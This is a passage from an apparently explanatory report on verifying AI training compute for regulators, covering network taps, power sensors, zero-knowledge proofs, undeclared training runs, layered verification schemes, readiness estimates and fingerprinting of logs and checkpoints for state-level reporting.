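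| Network taps | The traffic fits the declared work | Target below 10% | None; a design only | Guards and inspections prevent tampering |
| Power and other sensors | The chips were training | Almost none | Eight chips | The owner cannot forge readings |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Sampled steps followed a secret method | 2% to 10%, estimated | One fine-tuning step at 13 billion parameters, with an older method | Exactly repeatable arithmetic and an honest network tap |

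### Runs that nobody declared

Random checks cover only the steps that the developer recorded. Suppose Larkmoor keeps an accurate record of training one model and secretly trains a second with 2 × 10^26 operations on other chips. None of the recorded steps is false, so f is zero in the sampling formula and the chance of detection is zero, even if a checker repeats all 500,000 steps.

A regulator can catch one version of this. If Larkmoor records the main run but leaves out the reinforcement learning and releases the model, the released parameters will not match the last recorded checkpoint. An auditor who can fingerprint the model that customers use would notice the mismatch. This check does not work for a model that Larkmoor never releases, such as a teacher for distillation.

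Baker and colleagues divide checks on compute into two groups. For declared compute, verifiers have to confirm that the developer's account is accurate and that the models it describes follow the rules. For undeclared compute, they have to confirm that known data centres did no unreported work and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will target the weakest of these four checks, so the whole system is only about as reliable as that check. Re-running a sample covers only the first check, whether the developer's account is accurate.

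Their report describes six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so the system can still work if one layer fails.

1. Security features in the chips, which sign records of what ran.
2. Network taps.
3. Power meters and similar sensors, combined with re-running samples on computers that both sides trust.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Spying by national intelligence agencies.

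The last three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping a large project secret. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they are, and they will get weaker if AI takes over more of the engineering. For hidden data centres, the first three layers need supply-chain measures, such as tracking each chip from the factory or building chips that stop working without regular approval.

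### How soon the tools could be ready

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Years of research for most methods; under two years to design and test one secure add-on for existing chips |
| Baker and colleagues | No date; developers could probably get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | For methods built into hardware, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility" |
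| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | About 36 months to a proof of concept; six to ten years for purpose-built chips |

The first row comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The third comes from *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board that reports the range of experts' views. The estimates differ partly because they describe different things. A proof of concept may work on a cooperative company's cluster long before it can withstand a hostile government.

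The 36-month estimate would mean mid-2029, which looks optimistic because it depends on solving 13 open problems, several at the same time. The riskiest is proving the backward half of a training step, which works out how to change each parameter, for a model with at least a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has done this. They presumably mean in the chips' own arithmetic, since they also cite older systems that proved training steps in simplified arithmetic. If it is impossible, they would have to rethink the method.

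### Whether domestic reporting needs such proofs

Most of these designs are for agreements between rival states. Baker and colleagues allow for the possibility that a government, its chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers work together to deceive the inspector. California is in a much easier position because it can subpoena Larkmoor's logs, get invoices from a cloud company that has little reason to forge them, and question engineers under oath. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technical tools even between countries, and within a country a court can order such access.

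A domestic regulator also has less need for a proof that hides the code, because an auditor bound to secrecy can simply read it. A proof could establish exactly how many operations went into recomputation or the six lost days, but not whether the law counts them, and those disputes matter most near the threshold. Nor would it verify revenue or reveal an incident that the company failed to report.

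Subpoenas and audits usually come months after the training, by which time a company may have deleted or rewritten its logs. The states' five-year record-keeping rule covers published documents but not checkpoints. If Larkmoor had to file a fingerprint of its job logs and checkpoints every month, an auditor could later tell whether anyone had changed them, and the filing would cost almost nothing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise suggests starting with cryptographic records and self-reporting while better hardware is developed. A fingerprint does not show that a log was true when the company wrote it, so the auditor would still have to compare the log with the invoices.

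The same fingerprints could make test results more reliable, and for the largest developers those results matter more than the compute total. A developer can test one version of a model and release another, as Meta did when it entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena. If Larkmoor filed a fingerprint of the version it tested for biological misuse, an auditor could check whether customers were using the same one. Chips with the right security features could eventually run this check automatically.

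Stronger proofs would be more useful where subpoenas do not reach. A developer might train a model in a country whose courts ignore requests from California or New York, then offer it to Americans online. A state could require such a company to provide a proof before selling in the state, but it would still depend on someone in that country to install and guard the network taps.
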